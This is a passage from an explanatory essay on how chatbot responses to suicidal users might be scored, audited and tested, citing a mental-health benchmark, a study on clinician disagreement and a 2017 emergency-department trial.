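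OpenAI's MentalHealthBench contains 1,215 synthetic conversations in 19 languages, divided into non-acute, high-risk and emergency cases, according to DoNews' *OpenAI发布心理健康对话基准MentalHealthBench* (2026), a machine-written news brief. The users include teenagers, adults and caregivers. Clinicians from 22 countries helped write 5,262 criteria for good replies, about 4.3 per conversation, which are weighted by importance.

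Suppose weighted scoring gives a reply to Joan 5 points for asking directly about suicide, 4 for naming a helpline in her country, and 3 for answering her practical question about the note. A reply that asks about suicide and helps with the note, but names no helpline, gets 8 points out of 12, or 67%. In a non-acute conversation about a dull job, the criteria might give no points for a helpline and several for useful advice. A chatbot that sent both users the same crisis message would then lose points in the second conversation.

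Testing whether a chatbot eases its measures once a crisis has passed requires a user who responds, so a good score on prewritten conversations isn't enough. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), a safety report on two models, lists MentalHealthBench alongside separate tests in which simulated users try to provoke bad replies. A company could adapt such simulations by having the user recover halfway through and checking when each measure ends.

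Outside auditors would find a graded response harder to check than a binary gate. They would have to count two kinds of error at six cut-offs, one for each measure, instead of at a single cut-off, and also check the expiry dates. The estimates would also need to be accurate, so that about 2% of users with an estimate of 2% are in crisis. To confirm this to within one percentage point, clinicians would have to read about 750 conversations with that estimate, then do the same at other levels. Akpinar and colleagues caution that such accuracy may not carry over from test data to live traffic, so a company would have to repeat the work on its own chats, and again after each major change to its software.

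Stanford HAI's *Stanford Study Exposes Major Flaw in AI Mental Health Safety Testing* (2026) also reports that clinicians rarely agree on which replies are safe. More levels give them more to disagree about. Auditors could still catch some faults without settling those disagreements. For example, they could give the system versions of the same conversation with increasingly strong signs of danger and check that the measures never get weaker.

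### Whether it helps anyone

No company has published a trial showing that graded measures in a general chatbot lead to fewer suicide attempts or shorter crises. The nearest evidence is a study by Ivan Miller and colleagues (2017) of 1,376 patients who came to eight American emergency departments with recent suicidal thoughts or a recent attempt. The hospitals first gave their usual care, then began asking every patient about suicide, and finally added safety planning and a series of follow-up phone calls. Over the next year, 23% of patients from the first phase attempted suicide, 22% from the second and 18% from the third.

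The hospitals didn't assign patients to the phases at random, so something else that changed over time may explain the results. But the pattern suggests that asking does little by itself and that the follow-up is what helps. A chatbot that asks Joan a careful question and then only shows her a phone number may resemble the second phase more than the third.

A chatbot company could run the much larger trial needed to detect an effect on suicide attempts. In America, 0.6% of adults attempt suicide each year, and a trial would need about 250,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall of one tenth in that rate. ChatGPT has more than enough users, but OpenAI would have to get their consent and find out what happened to them afterwards, and those who were worst off might be the least likely to reply. OpenAI could learn sooner whether people who were asked a direct question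 then contacted a friend or a helpline, though that wouldn't prove that fewer of them came to harm.
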